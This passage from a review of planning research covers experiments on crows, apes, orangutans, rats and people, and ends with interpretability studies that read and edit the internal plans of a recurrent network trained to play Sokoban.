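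Taylor and Suddendorf then joined researchers who had interpreted animal results more generously, and together they agreed on a test in advance. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), crows first learned which tool worked with each of three devices: a stick got food out of a tube, a stone opened a platform box, and a hook worked a dispenser. They then learned a routine using only the tube, in which they saw it baited with food, chose an object from a tray five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that.

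In the test, the crows saw the platform box on some trials and the dispenser on others. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple. A crow that picked the tool with the best recent record would have taken the stick, which was now useless. Of the four crows that reached this stage, one chose correctly on nine trials out of ten, two on seven, and one on three. Guessing among the five objects would give about two correct choices.

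This is better evidence than the raven experiment, because no single ranking of the tools could produce those choices. But association might still explain them. The crows knew that stones go with platform boxes, so remembering the box might have prompted them to take a stone even if they weren't thinking about returning to the box. Boeckle and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't exclude it. They suggest visibly removing or destroying the apparatus before the crow chooses. A crow that was planning should then take the apple, while one that was only matching a tool to a memory should still take the tool.

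As another safeguard, Lind suggests giving no rewards during the test, as in outcome devaluation. Specific predictions about quantity would also help. Musgrave and colleagues mention an experiment in which apes could make tools for a later task that needed at least eight, but made fewer than two on average. Critics take this as a sign that apes don't anticipate the particular situation they will face.

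### Crows solving problems in several steps

The crow experiment with the ten-minute wait required only one tool. Another kind of test involves more steps and almost no wait. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) gave crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, they noted that several mechanisms can produce such behaviour. For example, if the crow can see everything, each tool it obtains can cue the next step.

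In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) made this harder by using a wooden screen so that a crow at one part of the problem couldn't see the others. In one problem, the crow had a stick. One compartment held a stone it could pull out with the stick, another held a second stick, and a third held meat in a platform box that only a stone would open. The crow inspected the compartments for a minute, then picked up its stick within 15 seconds. It had to fetch the stone, ignore the second stick, and take the stone to the box. In a second version, it started with a stone and needed a stick.

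Eleven of the 14 crows eventually reached 16 correct trials out of 20 on the version that began with a stick. One got all 20 right from the start. Only four managed the version that began with a stone, perhaps because wild crows use sticks but not stones.

Gruber and colleagues also wanted to know whether the crows chose a compartment before setting off or worked out the answer on the way. In 2017, a crow could carry its tool to one compartment, look, and move on to another, but in 2018 the experimenters counted this as an error. Two of the 2018 crows still solved the stick version with few mistakes, so they must have chosen their first destination without looking again.

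A crow could solve both versions by always fetching the kind of tool it wasn't holding. The second experiment therefore added trials on which the crow could take its stone straight to the meat, and fetching a stick would be a mistake. Four of eight crows learned to handle the mix of trials, taking 25, 26, 39 and 69 trials. In a third experiment, both side compartments held the same kind of tool, but the crow could extract only one of them with the tool it started with. Three crows scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 when they started with a stick. When they started with a stone, only one of the three solved the task within 60 trials.

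These results are good evidence that crows can remember what is where and use it to choose. They are weaker evidence that the crows worked through a sequence, because a slightly longer rule handles all three experiments:

- If your tool fits the apparatus with the meat, take it there.
- If not, take it to an apparatus that it fits and that holds the other kind of tool.

A crow could follow this rule one step at a time. With only two kinds of tool, the other kind is always the one it needs. A third kind would make the test stricter. Suppose a crow holding a stick could fetch either a stone or a hook, and only the hook would release the meat. To choose correctly, the crow would have to consider the last step before taking the first. Ideally, the test would use a pairing of tool and apparatus that had never directly earned the crow food.

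### Why a long delay is different from a long sequence

The experiments put different demands on the animals.

| Experiment | Wait before the object is useful | Actions after choosing | Need changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jays that had eaten their fill of one food | Until they could collect it | Collect the food | Yes |
| Mulcahy and Call's apes | Up to 14 hours | Carry the tool back and use it | Not arranged |
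| Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens | Up to 17 hours | Use the stone or hand over the cap | Not arranged |
| Boeckle and colleagues' crows | 10 minutes | Use the tool | Not arranged |
| Gruber and colleagues' crows | Seconds | Fetch a second tool and use it | No |

A long wait tests whether the animal can resist other rewards and hold on to what it will need, but it doesn't make the choice more complicated. The raven that waits 17 hours has to pick one object and use it in one way, and a stored value can last overnight. Making the wait even longer would do little to rule out Lind's explanation.

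A long sequence tests whether the animal can combine several pieces of knowledge. In the four-box maze, the agent has to consider the second turn before it can judge the first, even if the whole run takes a few seconds. Putting an umbrella by the door for tomorrow means looking a day ahead, but it involves only a step or two. Each added step multiplies the number of possible sequences, which a longer delay doesn't do. An animal could therefore be good at planning long sequences and poor at preparing for distant needs, or the reverse.

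The crows' hidden tools are more relevant to the working definition of planning than the ravens' overnight wait, which is more useful for testing whether an agent will act for the sake of a distant result.

### Evidence from the wild

Captive animals may be able to do things they never do in the wild, so researchers have also looked for planning there. Musgrave and colleagues examined about 25 hours of video from termite nests in the Republic of Congo. Chimpanzees there pull termites out with a thin, brush-tipped stem. At underground nests, they first need a strong stick to make a hole.

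Chimpanzees brought 190 of the 239 stems with them. They more often picked up the strong sticks at the nest, where other chimpanzees leave them and the sticks last for weeks or months. They never brought a strong stick to an above-ground nest, where it would have been useless, and seven times they brought both a stem and a strong stick to an underground nest. Adults and adolescents brought about 85% of their stems and juveniles about 61%, so the behaviour seems to develop with age.

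This pattern suggests that the chimpanzees knew what kind of nest they were going to. But the cameras covered only a small area and often missed where a chimpanzee got its tool. Some may have seen the nest before looking for a stem. Even those that got a stem out of sight of the nest were probably already hungry for termites, and Musgrave and colleagues classify the behaviour as, at a minimum, planning for a current need. Repeated success could also have taught a chimpanzee to pick stems on a familiar path.

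A few observations, each of a single animal, come closer to showing preparation for a different state. van Schaik and colleagues mention a zoo chimpanzee that collected stones before opening time and later threw them at visitors. *Innovative multi-material tool use in the pant-hoot display of a chimpanzee* (Watson, Lambeth and Schapiro, 2022) describes another captive male, filmed preparing a rubber tub as a drum before a noisy display. He may have anticipated the excitement to come, but in several of the videos his face already looked excited while he prepared.

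Van Schaik and colleagues studied whether male orangutans in Sumatra call in the direction they later travel. Large males with cheek pads make loud calls that carry for over a kilometre, and they face one way throughout each call. The researchers recorded the direction of 1,169 calls by 15 males and measured the angle between each call's direction and the direction of the male's later position. If the two were unrelated, the angle would average 90 degrees.

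After a male's first unprovoked call of the day, the median angle between the call's direction and his later travel was 45 degrees after one hour and 59 degrees after five. It stayed clearly below the 90 degrees expected by chance for eight hours. Calls from around the evening nest predicted his direction the next day until about four in the afternoon, with median angles mostly between 50 and 62 degrees. They did so for much of the day even when the call pointed well away from the direction he had just been travelling. Females seemed to use this information, as they tended to set off the next morning towards where they had heard the call, though there were only 13 such cases.

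This is hard to explain as a reaction to something the male could see, since he slept in between and often made detours for food. He must have kept some lasting preference for a direction or a place. But the prediction is loose, because an angle of 50 degrees is far from a straight course. Also, 30 of the 41 unprovoked evening calls came from one dominant male. We also can't tell from the calls how he chose. He might have compared several destinations, or just been heading for a place that had been good before. To find out which, researchers would need to know what alternatives he had and see whether he changed course when he learned that his destination had become worthless, which is very difficult to arrange in a swamp forest.

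## Measuring how far ahead people and animals look

In a game, unlike in the wild, a researcher knows every option the player has and can work out what someone looking one, two or five steps ahead would choose. Most estimates of look-ahead depth come from comparing these predictions with people's actual choices.

### Working backwards from choices

Suppose a player chooses left or right and then makes two forced moves. Going left gives 3, −5 and 10 points over the three moves, while going right gives 1 point per move. The value of each choice depends on how many moves the player counts.

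| Moves counted | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8% |

The last column allows for noise, because people don't always pick the option they value most. A common rule is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q(right) − Q(left)]))

where Q is the value at the depth in question and β sets how consistent the player is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at high values the player nearly always takes the better option. The table uses β = 0.5.

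If the player turns right, a depth of two explains the choice best. If depths of one, two and three were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 22%, 72% and 6%. The average depth is 1.84 moves, though a player can only look ahead a whole number of moves. A left turn would be harder to interpret, because depths of one and three both predict it. Researchers therefore set many problems with different payoffs.

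*Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (Steffen, Marković and colleagues, 2023) used this method with a game in which people fly a spaceship between six planets. On each step, the player either moves to the next planet or makes a jump that sometimes misses. The average planning depth was 2.1 steps for 25 younger adults and 1.8 for 27 older ones. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 107 people and found averages of about 2.2 steps for the younger adults and 1.5 for the older ones.

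Some of Steffen and colleagues' problems allowed three actions and others only two. Most people had an average depth of at least 2 in the longer problems and below 2 in the shorter ones. The model allowed a maximum depth of two in the shorter problems, so any uncertainty about a person's depth would pull the average below 2. This could explain the lower averages, though Steffen and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that people limit their effort.

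Other things can look like shallow planning. Someone who foresees a distant reward but gives it little weight will choose much like someone who never looked that far. Sass and colleagues could not estimate this discounting and planning depth together, so they assumed that people did not discount later rewards. Steffen and colleagues add that a person who plans to the end with a faulty memory of the rules could make the same choices as one who stops early.

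### Branches that people don't follow

Describing planning by a single depth also assumes that people look equally far along every path. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people stop looking ahead early on paths that begin badly. The 46 participants used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost points, and each problem allowed two to eight moves, so the longest problems had 256 possible sequences.

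The researchers compared several models of how people chose. The simplest one searched every sequence to the end, and its preferred move matched the participants' choice 77% of the time. A better model could stop at any point and count everything beyond as zero. If p is the probability of stopping after a move, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state, the value of the move is

Q(s, a) = r + (1 − p) max Q(s′, a′)

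The pruning model has two values of p, one for moves that bring a large loss and one for all other moves. Suppose a player can lose 70 points and then gain 140, or gain 20 and then lose 20. The first path is worth 70 in total and the second 0. If the player stops searching after a large loss with probability 0.6 and after other moves with probability 0.2, the first path seems to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and the second 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. The player takes the worse path because the search usually stops before it reaches the 140.

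In 40 of the 46 participants, the fitted probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. To test whether this was a deliberate way of saving effort, Huys and colleagues set a different large loss for each of three groups. In the group that could lose 140, pruning didn't lower the best possible score, because an equally good path always avoided the loss. In the groups that could lose 100 or 70, pruning did lower it, but people pruned about as much as in the first group. The researchers concluded that a large loss cuts off the search by reflex. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after the models allowed for this.

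The best model, which matched 91% of choices, also needed something like a cached value. One move lost the player 20 points but led to a box from which they could win 140. When people had at least two moves left, they rightly made this move about 90% of the time. When they had only one move left, they could no longer reach the 140 and would have done better with a move that gained 20, but they still made the losing move on about 40% of those trials. Even so, a purely habitual model fitted far worse than the planning models. On half the trials, people also had to enter the whole sequence before anything moved, so they must have held at least part of a plan in memory.

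Pruning by probability seems to save more effort and reduce performance less. In the spaceship game, a full search of three steps has 64 branches, because a jump can end in three places. Sass and colleagues found that people's choices fitted a model that ignores the less likely landings, which leaves eight branches. In simulations, this shortcut lost no performance when jumps succeeded 90% of the time, and it achieved 89% of the best possible performance when they succeeded half the time.

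### Depth in a board game

These tasks limit how far ahead anyone can look. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), people played a game with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

The researchers' model uses a value function to score each position by counting useful patterns, such as an unfinished line, and weighting each one. It then searches from the most promising move. For example, it might score two possible moves for Black at 2.3 and 1.8. It explores the first move further and finds that White's best reply would lower the score to 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model explores that one next. The model also drops moves with low scores, adds random noise to its scores, and sometimes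 overlooks a pattern, as an inattentive person might.

The researchers fitted these settings to each of 40 players, then used the model to predict moves they had left out of the fitting. It predicted 41% of them correctly, on a board with 36 squares. The fitted depth was usually between four and six moves, measured along the best line of play the model had found. That line includes the opponent's moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each player.

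Other evidence suggests that the fitted depth reflects real mental work. The size of the model's search helped predict how long people took over a move, and the squares it searched resembled those people looked at. When players had only 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, the fitted depth rose with the time allowed. It also rose with practice, both over five laboratory sessions and among 1,000 users of a mobile app. The laboratory players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns for 46.

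The estimate of four to six is less certain than the increase with practice. It is higher than players' own accounts and some earlier estimates suggest. Noise builds up along each line of the model's search, so it plans later moves only loosely. The search also stops at random, often continuing after the model's choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. Researchers can't infer from people's choices how strict this rule should be, but practice still increased the estimated depth under a range of settings.

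People playing a game for the first time may look much less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games once each. A model that looks one move ahead and uses simple rules about making and blocking lines predicted their moves better than an expert model with a depth of about five. The simpler model was the best of three in 37 of 41 games. The expert model also had a more elaborate value function, so depth was not the only difference. Late in a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, deeper versions predicted moves about as well.

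Practice may explain part of the gap between the two studies. But app users in the four-in-a-row study already had a fitted depth above five in their first 20 games, so the estimate probably depends heavily on the model too.

Collins and colleagues also asked 238 people to judge the fairness of various games they had not yet played. The answers best matched a model that simulates about six complete games and chooses each move by looking only one move ahead. So a person can imagine a long sequence of moves while searching very little at each step, and researchers should report the length of the sequence and the depth of the search separately.

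### Matching depth to the problem

People may also vary how far ahead they look from one problem to the next. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. Players had 60 seconds per puzzle to collect every gem on a grid by tracing a path that visited no point twice. In the easiest puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time worked. In others, doing so led to a dead end, and the player had to consider up to eight gems together.

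The researchers wrote eight planners that differed only in depth. A planner with a depth of three finds the shortest path that collects any three gems, follows it, and then plans again. For each puzzle, they counted how many gems each of 65 participants collected before first turning back, and identified which planner made those counts most likely. In every group of puzzles, the planner that most often fit best was the one with the smallest depth that could solve them. The researchers concluded that people match their first plan to what the puzzle requires.

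One of the study's checks weakens this conclusion. Planners fitted people's behaviour better when they sometimes moved at random. With this noise included, a planner that always looked eight gems ahead fitted the behaviour about as well as one that adapted its depth. People also tended to travel through well-connected points, even when this took them off the shortest path, which none of the planners would do.

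Eluchans and colleagues state that their study does not identify the algorithm people use. People might judge a puzzle's difficulty at a glance and choose a search depth, or they might start with a shallow search and extend it until they find a path that works. Both methods could produce the same first path. But people probably weren't relying on stored values, because nobody saw the same map twice.

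The estimates also use different units, so nobody should rank them on one scale.

| Study | What counts as one step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steffen and colleagues | One action by the spaceship | 2.1 for younger adults, 1.8 for older adults |
| Sass and colleagues | One action by the spaceship | About 2.2 and 1.5 |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | One move by either player | 4 to 6, rising with practice |
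| Collins and colleagues | One move by either player | 1 fits first-time players better than about 5 |
| Eluchans and colleagues | One gem, often several grid points away | 1 to 8, depending on the puzzle |

A fitted depth is most useful for comparing people or conditions under the same model, such as players before and after practice. It is a poor measure of how many steps people think ahead.

### Making more of the process visible

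Frederick Callaway and colleagues have used a design in which people plan a route on a map where the rewards are hidden, and pay a small fee for each reward they uncover. The order of their clicks shows which outcomes they considered and when they stopped looking.

In the four-box maze, suppose each look subtracts 1 from the player's winnings and the player knows that no box holds more than 10. A player who uncovers the 10 first should stop and keep 9, because uncovering every box would leave only 6. Callaway and colleagues reported in 2022 that people adapted their search to the rewards available, much as an ideal planner would if thinking reduced its reward, though they departed from that ideal in some consistent ways.

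This is good evidence about evaluation and comparison, because the experimenter can see which outcomes a person had available before choosing. It is weaker evidence about recall, because the map is on the screen and people don't have to remember which move leads where. People may also search differently when looking costs money than when it takes only mental effort.

Thinking aloud is an older method. In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which chess players described their thoughts while choosing a move. He proposed that strong players search a tree of moves repeatedly, going deeper each time. Yet the players' descriptions showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that later studies disagree about whether experts search more deeply, and that no theory yet describes step by step how people plan in chess. Players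 who think aloud can tell researchers which moves they considered, but may leave out anything too quick to put into words.

Response times are easier to collect in large numbers. One study that Kuperwajs and colleagues review used 12.5 million online chess games and a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players spent longer on positions where deeper search would help more, and this pattern was clearer in stronger players. This suggests that people plan more when it's worthwhile. However, a long pause doesn't reveal what a player was thinking about, and they may have been hesitating between two moves without looking any further ahead.

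### Paths ahead in the rat's brain

Brain recordings can show some of what an animal represents during such a pause. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular spot. Once researchers know which spot each cell responds to, they can work out from the cells' activity which place the brain is representing.

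The activity of place cells in a rat's hippocampus usually represents the rat's current location. But when the rat stops at a junction, the activity sometimes represents successive positions along one of the paths ahead, and can then do the same for another path. These sweeps follow one path at a time and often occur while the rat turns its head back and forth between the options, a behavior psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Rats do this when they know the maze but not which way to go. The head movements fade as a route becomes automatic and return when the rewards change.

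Forward sweeps are direct evidence that the rat retrieves knowledge of where a path leads, which the working definition calls recall. Evaluation needs this prediction of where the path leads and some sign of how good the destination is. Researchers have found activity consistent with such a sign in a part of the rat's brain involved in reward during the pauses. When sweeps alternate between paths, comparison becomes more plausible, but a rat could represent two paths in turn without ranking them.

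A second kind of sequence occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported such sequences in rats that repeatedly returned to a remembered food site in an open arena. Just before a rat set off, the sequences often traced the path it was about to take, even when it had not previously travelled from that starting point to that goal. Replaying an old journey shouldn't produce this match. It suggests that the rat had formed a route before moving, but a single route to a known goal is little evidence that the rat compared different routes.

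### Whether replay guides the next choice

Ripple sequences can run backwards along the path a rat has just taken, especially after a reward, and they also occur during sleep. Researchers call this replay. A sequence that ends at a familiar feeding place might be a plan to go there or a memory of having eaten there, and in many experiments the rat's goal is a place where it has already eaten.

In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested whether replay guides a rat's next choice, using a maze in which the location of the reward changed over time. They found that the places replayed just before a rat chose where to go were unrelated to the choice that followed. Replay was more often of places where the rat had previously found food and places it had not visited recently. They concluded that replay helps to store and maintain memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

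This is strong evidence against reading every replay as a plan. It doesn't rule out planning in that maze, because the rats could have planned using other neural activity, including the forward sweeps at junctions. Replay could also be part of background planning, which updates the values of places the rat might need later. In that case, there would be no reason to expect replay to match the rat's next choice.

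Experiments that disrupt the activity show that it matters, but not exactly how. Rats learn some mazes more slowly when researchers interrupt their ripples. Because the interruptions occur during learning, the rats may have failed either to store what they experienced or to use it when choosing. Interrupting ripples also makes rats look back and forth more at junctions, so one process may partly compensate for the other. Temporarily silencing the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain, reduces this looking and disrupts the forward sweeps.

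In 2017, Kevin Miller and colleagues reported that temporarily silencing the upper part of the hippocampus made rats' choices less model-based in a version of the two-step task. They had trained the rats on the task beforehand to avoid the problem of learning. The result supports the idea that the hippocampus helps rats use a world model, but silencing a whole region also removes its other functions. A more decisive experiment would change which path a sweep represents and test whether the rat then takes a different path.

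### How fast people simulate

Researchers can rarely record from place cells in people, so they rely mainly on recordings from outside the head. One method is magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants first look at pictures that stand for the states in a task, and researchers train a classifier to recognize the pattern of activity that goes with each picture. Later, while participants are choosing, researchers check whether those patterns appear in the same order as the states would in the task.

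Kuperwajs and colleagues describe sequences of states that unfold at two speeds. In some studies, successive states are 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, which is probably too fast for anyone to notice. Studies using newer methods have also found a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state and is closer to what deliberate planning feels like. It occurred in the hippocampus and later in the prefrontal cortex. Nobody yet knows whether the fast and slow sequences have different functions.

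This difference in speed affects how much planning can fit into a pause. In the spaceship game, the younger adults in the study by Sass and colleagues took about 8.6 seconds to choose their first action when jumps were reliable. At 800 milliseconds a state, they could simulate about ten states in that time, which is most of the 14 in the three-step tree without unlikely landings but only a fraction of the 84 in the full tree. At the faster speeds, they could simulate 40 to 200 states. These estimates are rough, because people also need time to look at the screen and press a key.

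These sequences show that people retrieve learned links between states without seeing those states. Some studies have also found that the outcomes people simulate are related to the choices they make, which is relevant to evaluation. Sequences that appear when a person receives a reward fit background planning better, because the choice they might improve has not yet come up. All this evidence is mostly correlational. The simulation may shape the choice, or the person may lean towards an option and then think about where it leads.

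### Learning when to stop and think

In 2024, Kris Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar modeled one way that pauses, replay and choices might be connected. They trained a recurrent network to find rewards in small mazes. At each point, the network could either move or pause to imagine a series of moves generated by its current policy. Imagining took time that it could have spent collecting rewards, so it had to learn when pausing was worthwhile.

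The network learned to pause more when planning was more useful, and this pattern helped explain why people in the same task thought longer before some moves than others. Its imagined routes also resembled replay recorded from rats. The network became more likely to take an imagined route if it reached the goal and less likely if it failed.

This complicates the search for a match between replay and behaviour. A rat that imagines a bad path and then avoids it has used the simulation, even though it took a different path from the one it imagined. To test for this, researchers would have to separate promising replays from unpromising ones and check whether the two kinds push choices in opposite directions. The model shows that replay could work this way, but not that it does in the rats Gillespie and colleagues studied.

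Jensen and other colleagues later proposed a theory in which planning doesn't require stepping through the future. As the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) explains, it builds on the observation that different groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice represent different steps of future behaviour at the same time. The theory proposes that groups representing compatible steps excite each other, while groups representing incompatible steps inhibit each other. Given a starting point and a goal, the activity settles into a consistent sequence, much as the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object. Jensen and colleagues call this a spacetime attractor.

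In the four-box maze, one group of neurons might represent being at the left-hand junction after one turn, and another being at box B after two. If B is the goal, its group excites the group for the left-hand junction, because that junction leads to B. The left-hand group then inhibits the group for the right-hand junction, because the agent can't be at both at the same time. The whole route "left, then right" emerges together, without a sweep along one path and then the other.

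Recurrent networks that the researchers trained on difficult planning tasks developed the same solution, so it can be learned. In October 2025, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reported that the team had not yet tested the theory in real brains. If the theory is right, researchers might find no step-by-step sequences in an animal that is planning. They would have to look for several future steps represented at once, and check whether changing one of them changes the rest of the route.

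## Looking for plans inside networks that play puzzles and games

Researchers can test an artificial neural network far more directly than a brain. They can record all its activity, change part of it while the network is choosing a move, and rerun the same situation without the change. One of the most thoroughly studied examples is a network that plays Sokoban, the game for which Bush and colleagues wrote their definition of planning.

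### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, as long as the square behind it is free. Since the player can't pull boxes, pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game, with a memory laid out like the board. In the version that most later studies use, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square by combining its numbers with those of the neighbouring squares, using the same weights for every square. Before each move, the three layers update one after another, and they repeat this three times, making nine updates in total. Researchers call each round of three updates a tick. The network's memory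 carries over to the next move.

The training was model-free. Nobody gave the network the rules, trained it to predict the next board or attached a search program to it. The algorithm made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy, the network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

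### Three behavioural signs

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They did not want their definition to rule out a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly just because of its inner workings. They looked for three behavioural signs of planning.

The first was generalisation to new levels. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 96% for an ordinary deep image-processing network. Three networks with planning built into their structure solved 84%, 57% and 56%. When tested with seven boxes after training with four, the Sokoban network lost only 3.5% of its performance, while the best of those three had lost 34% in an earlier version of this test.

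The second sign was that the network could learn from little data. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5% lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5%. If the networks had mainly memorised levels, we would expect the larger one to have the larger gap, because it can memorise more.

The third sign was that the network did better with extra thinking time. The researchers made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, but the network kept updating its memory, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, didn't improve.

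These results rule out a lookup table and make simple reactions unlikely. But good rules of thumb could also work on new levels, and extra time could help the network apply them more thoroughly. The ordinary image network scored 96%, so high success on new levels isn't enough to identify planning.

### Pausing and pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the thinking-time test with their own copy of the network. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than about 16 began to reduce it slightly. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) attribute the same 4.7% to showing the network the first board ten times, so the two papers report different amounts of extra time for the same gain.

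The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, without them it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which earned a quick point but blocked the rest of the level. The benefit was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search program, examined to solve a level, which suggests that the network works differently from A*.

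The network also sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps, before the network had made pushes that it couldn't undo.

The researchers tested whether these cycles were a substitute for standing still. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, they stopped the network just as it was about to start a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more.

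They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks waited more and walked in circles less, but spent about the same total time on the two. This is good evidence that most circling gives the network time to compute, though some of it may be accidental. It doesn't show what the network computes in that time.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

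Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network might store, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

They trained probes to read these facts from the memory of a single square. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights wₖ and calculates a score

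lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. With five answers and 32 numbers, it has only 160 weights, too few to solve a level by itself. The researchers trained other probes on the visible board to check how much they could predict without the network's memory. Those probes did much worse.

Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Researchers therefore report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the answer "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the real "up" squares that it finds:

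F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the player will push boxes up from four squares, and the probe predicts "up" for five squares, three of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is about 67%. A probe that never predicts "up" has an F1 score of 0, even though its predictions are correct for nearly every square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Some paths had gaps, such as a missing arrow in the middle.

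### Watching the plan change

The arrows change in the first few steps of a level. Some paths grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search when a program does it. It saves effort because finding two short paths that meet in the middle requires checking fewer possibilities than finding one long path.

Bush and colleagues also found examples in which the network seems to evaluate its plan. In one, the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route, then change to a longer one that works. In another, the network switches a box to a different target. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them by eye, and a path can also change because the network corrects an error without predicting any consequences.

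Measurements over many levels support the idea that the plan improves. The researchers held the network still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks, so the stored plan came to match the network's later actions more closely. The network also began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as the stored plans appeared.

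Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar link with pacing. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score for box movements was about 51%, compared with 68% at similar times when the network wasn't pacing. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at other times. The network therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

### Changing the plan to see what happens

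A probe can find information that the network stores but doesn't use. To find out whether the stored plan guides the network, Bush and colleagues changed it. They added the probe's own weights for a chosen answer to the memory of a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

This pushes the memory towards the pattern that the probe reads as, say, "down".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They edited the network's activations to encode "never" at the squares along the short route and a direction at the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of about the same size using the weights of untrained probes.

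| Layer changed | Player takes long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Meaningless changes sent the player the long way round on about 30% of attempts, but changes made with the trained probes did so far more often. The network was therefore using the information the probes had detected. The arrows for the rest of the route also changed, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan around the altered squares.

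### Why reading a plan is not enough

These were simple levels that the researchers had designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tried interventions on standard hard levels and obtained much more uneven results. They used a more precise method, which makes the smallest change to the memory h that raises the probe's score for the chosen answer to a set level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

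Here p is the probe's list of weights for that answer. If the score is already above α, the formula changes nothing. For probes with several directions, the researchers also set the other answers' scores to zero.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
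| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average counts every attempt to redirect the network, including attempts to make it push a box somewhere useless, such as against a wall. The network mostly didn't make those pushes. The best case counts a situation as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level. This measure is generous because it allows three attempts.

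The probe for the player's direction shows why reading a plan isn't enough to prove that the network uses it. The probe predicted the player's future movements fairly well, but changing what it read redirected the player only 7.1% of the time. Similarly, a speedometer needle shows a car's speed, but moving the needle won't make the car go faster. In the Sokoban network, the player's route mostly follows from where the boxes have to go. If researchers change the record of the route but leave the plan for the boxes alone, the network can recompute the old route.

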